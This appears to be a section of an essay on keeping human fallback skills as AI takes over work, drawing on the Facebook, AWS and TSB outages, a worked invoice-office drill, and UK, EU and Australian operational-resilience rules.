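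During routine maintenance at Facebook, somebody issued a command to check the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centers. The command disconnected the whole backbone. A separate program should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, stop advertising their own location when they lose contact with the data centers. They all did so at once, and computers outside the company could no longer find Facebook's sites.

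The same failure kept engineers from reaching the data centers over either the normal or the emergency network, and it disabled many of their diagnostic tools, which depended on DNS. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict security made it slow to get in and hard to change the equipment.

Restarting was also dangerous, because power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all traffic could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. Engineers brought the load back in steps, without another systemwide failure. The company credits its "storm" drills, in which engineers had practiced this after taking a service, a data center or a whole region offline. But it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

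This is the company's account of its own preparation, and nobody can know how the restart would have gone without the drills. Still, the explanation is credible because it is specific about where practice helped and where it was missing. The drills helped with the restart, which closely resembled what engineers had rehearsed, but they had not prepared anyone to get into a locked building without a network.

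Facebook also publicly defended the strict security that slowed the repair, saying that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. The lumberjack effect involves the same trade-off, although here locks and access rights rather than lost skill slowed the recovery.

### Amazon, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in automation that normally runs without a human operator. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program apply them independently, so that the system can keep working if one copy fails.

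That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The other copy was deleting outdated plans, and it deleted the old plan that had just gone into use. This left DynamoDB's regional address blank and the automation unable to apply any further plan, so people had to repair it.

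Engineers repaired the fault fairly quickly. It began at 11:48 p.m., and they had traced it to DNS within 50 minutes and restored all the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. But the whole disruption lasted more than 14 hours, because other systems had broken down in the meantime.

One of them manages the physical servers on which customers run their programs. It had lost its registrations with many of these servers and tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that renewals expired before the system could complete them and went back into the queue. AWS writes that the situation "had no established operational recovery procedure". Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after the DNS repair, they limited incoming work and began selective restarts. That solved the problem in 74 minutes. If someone had already written down and rehearsed this remedy,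 the engineers might have saved most of the two hours, and a smaller backlog would have built up for the next system.

Later that morning, automatic health checks were removing working equipment. Monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36, which resolved the connection errors. As at Knight Capital, responding well depended partly on knowing which automation to stop.

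Afterward, AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault, which was possible only because it had another way to maintain the records. It also announced tests for the recovery software that had jammed. The tests should catch the same fault if it returns, but they don't give engineers practice in handling the next situation that has no procedure.

### Switching off the AI for a sample of invoices

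An office doesn't need a team of hundreds to borrow from these drills. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes real fallbacks from those that exist only in slide decks. A fallback is real when staff know what should trigger the switch to manual work and who may order it, they have practiced the switch, and managers have watched a team work without the AI.

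Suppose an office receives 600 invoices a day and its AI decides all of them. Once a month, on an unannounced day, a manager withholds 60 random invoices from the AI. Clerks decide them from the original documents, without the AI's summaries, its chat window or any other tool that would stop working if the AI did. Managers pick the clerks at random, so the best one isn't always on duty. Afterward the AI processes the same invoices, and an experienced person settles any disagreements between the AI and the clerks.

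The manager should also plant about five false invoices and stop them before they are paid. If clerks catch three of the five, their true detection rate could be from about 15 to 95 percent. If they catch 36 of 60 over a year, the range narrows to roughly 47 to 72 percent. A single drill can show that people don't know where the documents are, but it gives little information about how accurate they are.

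Measuring time is easier and gives an estimate of the backlog. The backlog after T days without the AI is T × (invoices arriving per day − invoices the clerks can decide per day). The figures below are invented and assume six clerks who each work seven hours a day.

| | First drill | After a year of drills |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per invoice | 12 | 8 |
| Invoices decided per day | 210 | 315 |
| Growth of the backlog per day | 390 | 285 |
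| Days until 1,000 invoices are waiting | 2.6 | 3.5 |

A year of practice makes the clerks 50% more productive and gains the office about one day. Choosing which invoices to handle first may help more. If 200 of the 600 are urgent, because a small supplier needs the money or a discount is about to expire, even clerks who haven't practiced can decide all of those and let the rest wait. So the drill should include this choice, and the written procedure should give the clerks a rule for making it.

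A sample of 60 invoices can't expose problems that appear only at high volume, such as a conference line that holds only 40 people. To find these, the office has to switch off the AI for all its work, perhaps for one day a year, with a manager who can switch it back on. If managers already know that nobody could take over, they can skip the drill and start training people. Google similarly exempts services that it knows would fail a test and records them as failures, but it doesn't exempt services because they would pass.

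Google also asks staff to treat failures in a drill as faults to repair, not as reasons to reprimand anyone. If clerks' drill results appear in their performance reviews, they may well find a way to look up the AI's answer.

### Days without AI

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show more interest in such exercises than experience with them. Lubnina's *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on employers' fears for their young staff, reports that partners at the Boston Consulting Group recommend "days without AI", much like school tests without a calculator. In an internal survey, nearly 90 percent of managers blamed declining skills on blind trust in AI answers. According to the column, Dropbox is considering memory exercises and puzzles, and the property firm JLL opened a room in Singapore where staff train their vision and attention. Neither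 would give a clerk practice in deciding invoices.

The website No AI Fridays promotes a rule that software teams write code by hand one day a week. Its one listed participant is htmx, a web programming project, and the announcement may be partly a joke. Even if teams followed the rule seriously, it would be practice rather than a test unless someone measured the results.

None of these drills is an AI-off exercise with published times and error rates, and none comes from a public body. Some organizations may have run one without publishing it, since firms seldom publish internal drills and a firm that did badly would have good reason to keep quiet. The Polish endoscopy centers came close to such an exercise unintentionally. A hospital or tax office with records from before it adopted AI could repeat their comparison cheaply.

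### How often and at what cost

Netflix's weekday and monthly drill schedules don't show how often people need to practice. Basiri and colleagues repeat experiments because the system keeps changing, so old results gradually stop being evidence about the current one. People forget at a different rate, which nobody seems to have measured for office work. Even for manual flying, where the question is much older, the FAA declined to recommend fixed practice quotas without better evidence.

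An organization with many similar offices could find out how often to drill by randomly assigning some offices to monthly drills and others to yearly drills, then testing them all on the same day. A single office with six clerks is too small for this comparison and would do better to start with monthly drills, lengthening the gap only if times and errors stay level.

Large drills are expensive. *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that Google's drill takes hundreds of staff several days and has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. A drill can also leave something dangerous behind, like the test data at Knight Capital. Google reviews every test beforehand, requires a plan for reversing it, and staffs a command center that can carry out the plan.

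The invoice drill is much cheaper. Sixty invoices at 12 minutes each take 12 hours a month, or 144 hours a year, and the full day adds 42 hours. At $40 an hour, the total is $7,440 a year. If the AI has a 10 percent chance each year of failing for several days, the drills pay for themselves when they reduce the loss from such a failure by more than $74,400. A firm with a thousand suppliers may easily save that much, but a small firm might reasonably skip the drills and accept paying late if the AI fails.

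### Failures that nobody thought to stage

Engineers can only stage failures they have thought of, and the worst failures are often ones they did not foresee. Facebook had never rehearsed the loss of its backbone. Netflix takes many of its ideas for drills from past outages, and Basiri and colleagues acknowledge that many failures come from combinations of events, which are too numerous to test in full. Financial regulators who require firms to test severe scenarios face the same limit.

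A staged failure often causes others that the organizers did not plan. In Google's earthquake exercise, some teams moved their services from the data center to their own workstations, which the organizers then cut off as well. The outage also broke the login system and locked most teams out of their computers, and so many people gave up and went to dinner at once that they overwhelmed the cafeterias. At Facebook, practice in restarting a region helped after a failure that no drill had covered, because a restart is much the same whatever caused the shutdown. An office will therefore benefit more from practicing for the loss of its AI in general than from scripting a particular cause.

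But switching off the AI only rehearses failures that people notice. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account system that failed to respond. During the October outage, that system responded with wrong information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. An invoice office that drills only with the AI off could likewise be unprepared for an AI that keeps running but makes mistakes. In some drills, it should run the AI in a copy of the system that can't send money, feed it last month's delivery records, and measure how long the clerks take to notice.

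## Operational resilience rules and the TSB failure

Netflix and Google choose to rehearse failures, but banks and insurers in several countries must do so under rules on operational resilience, the ability to keep an essential service running through a breakdown or to restore it before the harm becomes too great. British regulators developed most of their rules after April 2018, when TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over one weekend and locked many of them out of their accounts.

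### A weekend with no way back

Most of what follows comes from the *Final Notice* (2022) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, explained why it fined TSB.

TSB split from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers under a contract that allowed this for up to ten years. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to an adapted version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system, although it had never managed services from British subcontractors. The Stack reports that SABIS hired 85 other suppliers, and that TSB's chief risk officer warned in October 2017 that the bank still could not understand the resulting risks.

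Managers first planned the move for 5 November 2017, a date they later described as "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". When they saw they would miss it, TSB publicly promised a date in early 2018, almost a month before its board approved a new plan. Testing soon fell behind the new plan.

The new platform ran in two data centres at once, so one could carry on if the other failed. TSB intended to test the platform's performance with both running, but according to Tech Monitor it had no separate environment for performance tests, so testers had to use live equipment that already supported some services. SABIS suggested testing only one centre to avoid interrupting cash machines (FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*). TSB's IT department agreed informally and kept no record. It did not tell the board because it saw the question as purely technical.

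TSB moved its customers off the Lloyds system between 20 and 22 April 2018. Their data arrived intact, but the two data centres were not correctly configured to work together, and sessions on the app and the website failed. QA Financial reports that about 1.9 million people could not get into their accounts. Telephone banking and branch technology also failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Customers who gave up on one channel tried another, and some channels could not handle the extra traffic. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible once the data had moved.

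The app and website were much better within three days, but TSB did not return to normal until December 2018. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress (PQ Magazine's *TSB fined £48.65m for resilience failings*). QA Financial estimates the total cost at £330 million, while Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts it at £366 million.

### Assurances in place of a rehearsal

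Before the move, TSB had noted that its main suppliers' services could not stop for more than 24 hours without material damage to its business. Yet it never adequately tested whether it and SABIS could recover from a failure of this size. Earlier, smaller moves to the new platform had caused outages, and recovery was sometimes slow. These outages could have served as a warning, but managers expected the platform to mature in time.

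Two weeks before the move, SABIS confirmed in a letter that it was ready. Parts of the letter described what SABIS intended or expected, not work it had completed. The letter also relied on similar letters from subcontractors, which contained caveats, and TSB did not check whether SABIS had examined those critically. TSB's board received a 972-page memo recommending the move. QA Financial, citing an independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the system went live with more than 2,000 defects and that the board had heard of about 800.

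Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, told the BBC that SABIS had "rolled the dice" by testing only one data centre, and that the decision was kept from him and the board (BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). The PRA agrees that nobody took the decision to the board. But TSB's own IT department had accepted the proposal, so the bank can't put all the blame on its supplier.

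In December 2022 the PRA fined TSB £18.9 million and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, fined it £29.75 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling (Bank of England). The following April the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 (Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023)). The Bank of England said he had assured the board that SABIS was ready without properly considering whether he needed to investigate further. TSB's fines came to about a seventh of the lower estimate of what the failure cost the bank, and Knight Capital's penalty was also far smaller than its losses.

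TSB is not a clear example of the lumberjack effect. The bank replaced one system with another, and nobody has suggested that its cashiers had forgotten how to serve customers. Their skill was not enough, as with the erased database at PocketOS, because cashiers can't safely pay out money without seeing the customer's account, and TSB's branches depended on the same platform as its app. The second data centre, meant to make the bank more resilient, also introduced new ways to fail. IBM, which TSB called in during the crisis, listed the paired data centres among the features that had together "compounded risk".

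### Five duties under the UK rules

The PRA fined TSB under older, more general rules on care and control. The current framework dates from 2021 and took effect in March 2022. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within the limits they had set. The framework covers banks, insurers, the larger investment firms, exchanges and payment companies, among others.

A firm under these rules has to assume that something will break, whatever the cause and however unlikely. It then works out how much disruption its customers and the financial system can tolerate. Firms underinvest in recovery when others bear some of the loss. The rules partly correct this, because the limit on disruption depends on harm to outsiders as well as on the firm's own costs.

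| Step | What the firm does | Example in a payments department |
|---|---|---|
| Name the important business services | Lists the services to outside users whose disruption could do intolerable harm | Sending customers' payments, but not paying the firm's own staff |
| Set an impact tolerance for each | Decides the longest disruption that may be tolerated, with other limits if useful | Urgent payments may be at most one day late |
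| Map what each service depends on | Records the people, processes, technology, buildings and information behind it | The AI, its supplier, the cloud company and the clerks who can take over |
| Test severe but plausible scenarios | Checks whether the service would stay within its tolerance | The AI is unavailable for two days at the end of the month |
| Keep a self-assessment | Writes down the reasoning, the test results and the weaknesses, for the board to approve and regulators to inspect | A report that the clerks handled too few payments in the last test |

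Harm is intolerable, roughly, if people cannot easily recover from it. A refund that arrives two days late is an annoyance, but a family whose house payment fails on moving day may lose the house.

These duties might have helped TSB. Mapping would have shown that the app, the telephone service and the branches all ran on one platform. Testing for the loss of that platform would then have had to cover all three, whereas TSB's earlier, smaller failures affected only parts of the service. But a firm can map and test badly. TSB had a detailed test plan, many committees and a list of 22 risks, which did not change during the rest of the programme.

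### One department, four tolerances

The choice of tolerance can matter more than how well the firm performs. Suppose an AI that handles 50,000 payments a day fails for two days. The firm's 20 trained staff can each process 120 payments a day by hand, for a total of 2,400, or 4.8 percent of the normal volume.

| Tolerance the firm has set | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All payments go out the same day | Fails | The staff leave 47,600 undone on the first day |
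| The 2,000 most urgent go out the same day | Passes | The staff can do 2,400 |
| The AI is unavailable for at most two days | Passes | The AI is back in time, and the firm needs no trained staff at all |
| The backlog is gone within two days | Fails | 95,200 payments are waiting when the AI restarts |

In the last case, if the AI can process 60,000 payments a day, it can clear only 10,000 old payments a day while keeping up with new ones, so the backlog lasts another nine and a half days. A firm could therefore report the same outage as a disruption of two days or eleven and a half, depending on whether it counts the time spent clearing the backlog.

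This flexibility is reasonable because clearing everything by hand would take 417 people, and most payments can wait a day or two without serious harm. A tolerance that protects the urgent ones directs money to where it does the most good. But a firm could abuse the flexibility by working out how many payments its 20 people can clear and then classifying exactly that many as urgent. Supervisors need to ask how the firm arrived at 2,000, and whether customers whose payments just missed the cutoff would agree that they can wait.

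Even the comfortable pass depends on several conditions. If four of the 20 people are on holiday, the remaining 16 can process only 1,920 payments and the firm fails. It also fails if everyone is at work but lack of practice has slowed them from 120 payments a day to fewer than 100. If the AI also ranks payments by urgency, the staff lose that ranking when it fails and may spend the morning on refunds. A test would reveal these problems only if the staff process real payments in it, and multiplying 20 by 120 on paper would miss them.

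### The European and Australian versions

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It is narrower than the British framework because it covers only information technology, but its requirements are more detailed. Financial firms must manage their technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and, where a supplier supports a critical function, keep a strategy for leaving that supplier. For the Finnish accounting firm, an exit strategy would have been a list of what the old software did. Such a strategy gives a firm more choice of supplier, but carrying it out can be very risky. TSB's failure happened while it was moving off Lloyds' systems.

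Australia's CPS 230, a standard for banks, insurers and pension funds, took effect in July 2025. Like the British rules, it makes firms identify their critical operations and set limits on disruption. One of these limits is the minimum level of service the firm will maintain while it works by alternative means. In the example above, the firm would have to commit to a figure such as 2,000 payments a day, so it could not pass just by restarting the AI in time. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to measuring return-to-manual performance, although the alternative means could be a second program that runs without human operators.

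### When many firms share one supplier

Testing firms one at a time does not show whether their backup plans would work if they all needed them at once. Suppose 40 payment companies use the same AI, and each plans to hire ten temporary workers if the AI fails. The agencies have 150 people with the right training. Each plan works if only one company has a problem, but if the shared AI fails, the companies need 400 people on the same morning. Plans to switch to another supplier can fail for the same reason, because that supplier may not have room for 40 new customers at once.

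Some regulators therefore also oversee the suppliers. Under DORA, the EU's financial authorities had designated 19 technology providers as critical by July 2026 (National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026)). Under a similar UK regime, the Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them together. Designated suppliers must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026)).

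The rules for suppliers came into force in January 2025, but the Treasury did not designate any suppliers until July 2026, when it chose the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply financial firms with data, software and payment technology (Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for risks from their own suppliers.

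No company whose main business is AI models is on the list, although some of the cloud companies also sell access to such models. This gap could become important, because a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53 percent of financial firms' high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to the business (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The percentage does not show how many of these systems rely on the same few models and could therefore fail together.

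### The dispute over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs that scrutinizes the Treasury and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The committee accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposes the public and the financial system to harm (HFW's *AI in financial services* (2026)). Among other things, it wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks, and the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

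Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the accusation in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She described the evidence that financial firms were not yet using generative AI or AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but added that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". She wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and studying whether AI trading agents might all move in the same direction. An AI supplier could be designated if its failure would endanger financial stability.

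Both sides want tests that involve AI, and they differ mainly on whether existing rules, which don't mention any particular technology, are enough. Breeden's case is reasonable for a plain outage, because a bank whose AI stops working has much the same problem as one whose ordinary software stops. Its tolerance doesn't need to mention AI. Her case is weaker when several firms' AI systems make the same mistake at once, because each service may appear to be running normally.

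Breeden was specific about two kinds of AI scenario, one involving markets and the wider economy and the other involving attackers who use AI. An industry group that the Bank helps to lead had already published two scenarios of the second kind. She did not say whether the operational tests would include a bank's own AI giving wrong answers, or whether staff would have to take over from it.

On 8 October, regulators and firms completed SIMEX 26, an exercise the sector holds every two years, in which they rehearsed a worldwide disruption to cloud services. The Bank expects firms to act on what they learned (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026)). The same month, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI and announced plans for a framework on AI agents (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's round-up published two weeks later). The Treasury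 Committee welcomed the July designations but thought the government might also have to designate specific AI firms (Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026)).

### On time and wrong

These rules address one part of the lumberjack effect well but the rest poorly. They make a firm imagine losing its automation and find out what it could still do, which few managers would otherwise do when things are going well.

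Resilience rules mainly concern services that stop or slow down. Firms may also test scenarios with corrupted data, and an AI that sends money to the wrong accounts has surely disrupted a service once somebody notices. But a two-day tolerance is little use against a fault that runs for a year before anyone finds it. The insurer whose AI gradually went from denying 10 percent of claims to denying 13 percent would never exceed a tolerance, because every claimant got an answer on time, just as Robodebt's letters went out on schedule.

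Other rules partly address this problem. Breeden pointed to 2023 principles for banks on model risk, and the PRA has discussed with banks how to apply them to AI, including through independent checks and continuing monitoring. Following these principles makes a bank more likely to detect wrong outputs, but they don't specify who would do the work after the bank turned the model off.

The resilience rules also require a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. It can stay within its tolerance with trained clerks, a second AI from another supplier, or a simpler program that handles only urgent payments. This makes sense if the aim is to protect customers, who don't care who sends their money. But a firm can comply for years and still lose its last clerk who knows the work to retirement. The British rules make firms map the people behind a service, so the retirement should appear in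 the records, though the firm might not act on it.

The PRA drew one lesson about skill from the TSB case, which was that firms that outsource should keep enough expertise to manage the risks and should not concentrate it in one person. This is good advice, as the case of the Finnish accountants whose only expert resigned shows. But it concerns the ability to supervise a supplier, and a person can do that well without being able to do the supplier's work.

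Most firms outside finance have no comparable duty. Some operators of power grids, hospitals and transport networks have to plan for disruptions, but a retailer, a software company or an invoice office can hand a function to an AI without deciding how long its customers could manage without it. Even airlines mostly get advice rather than rules on how much pilots should fly by hand.

### What the rules cost

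The suppliers the Treasury has designated have complained little in public, and all of the first four welcomed the decision. Bloomberg's European director said in November that "a coherent global approach will be key", which is probably a polite warning about duplication. An international company has to satisfy British, European and Australian rules that define similar things differently. Banks seem content with general rules. Breeden wrote that industry had welcomed the PRA's flexible approach to AI, and many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. Firms might well object if regulators prescribed how many people must be able to do a job by hand.

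They would have a point if a firm had to be able to process all 50,000 payments by hand. If a trained employee costs £45,000 a year, or about £200 a working day, the firm would need 417 people at a cost of £18.8 million a year, and would have gained almost nothing from the AI. Keeping 20 people able to process the urgent payments would cost £48,000 a year if they had other jobs and practised one day a month, for a total of 240 working days.

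Testing also carries risks. SABIS suggested not testing the second data centre because a test on live equipment might have cut off cash machines. The PRA accepted that the danger TSB saw was real, but faulted the bank for never weighing it against the danger of not testing, and for not looking for ways to reduce the risk of skipping the test. A short interruption of cash machines on a quiet night, with a warning to customers, would have done much less harm than the failure that followed.

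Small firms have the strongest complaint, because mapping a service and documenting a test take nearly as much work in a small bank as in a large one. Heavy rules could keep competitors out. The PRA, which must take competition into account, replies that new banks can compete only if depositors trust them. This justifies rules for small banks, but not rules as elaborate as those for large ones.

Regulators could partly close the gap on human skill with little effort by asking each firm to report how many cases its staff handled without the AI in its last test, how long that took, and how many they got wrong. Firms that already run such tests have these numbers. A firm that has only multiplied 20 by 120 would have to run its first real test to get them.
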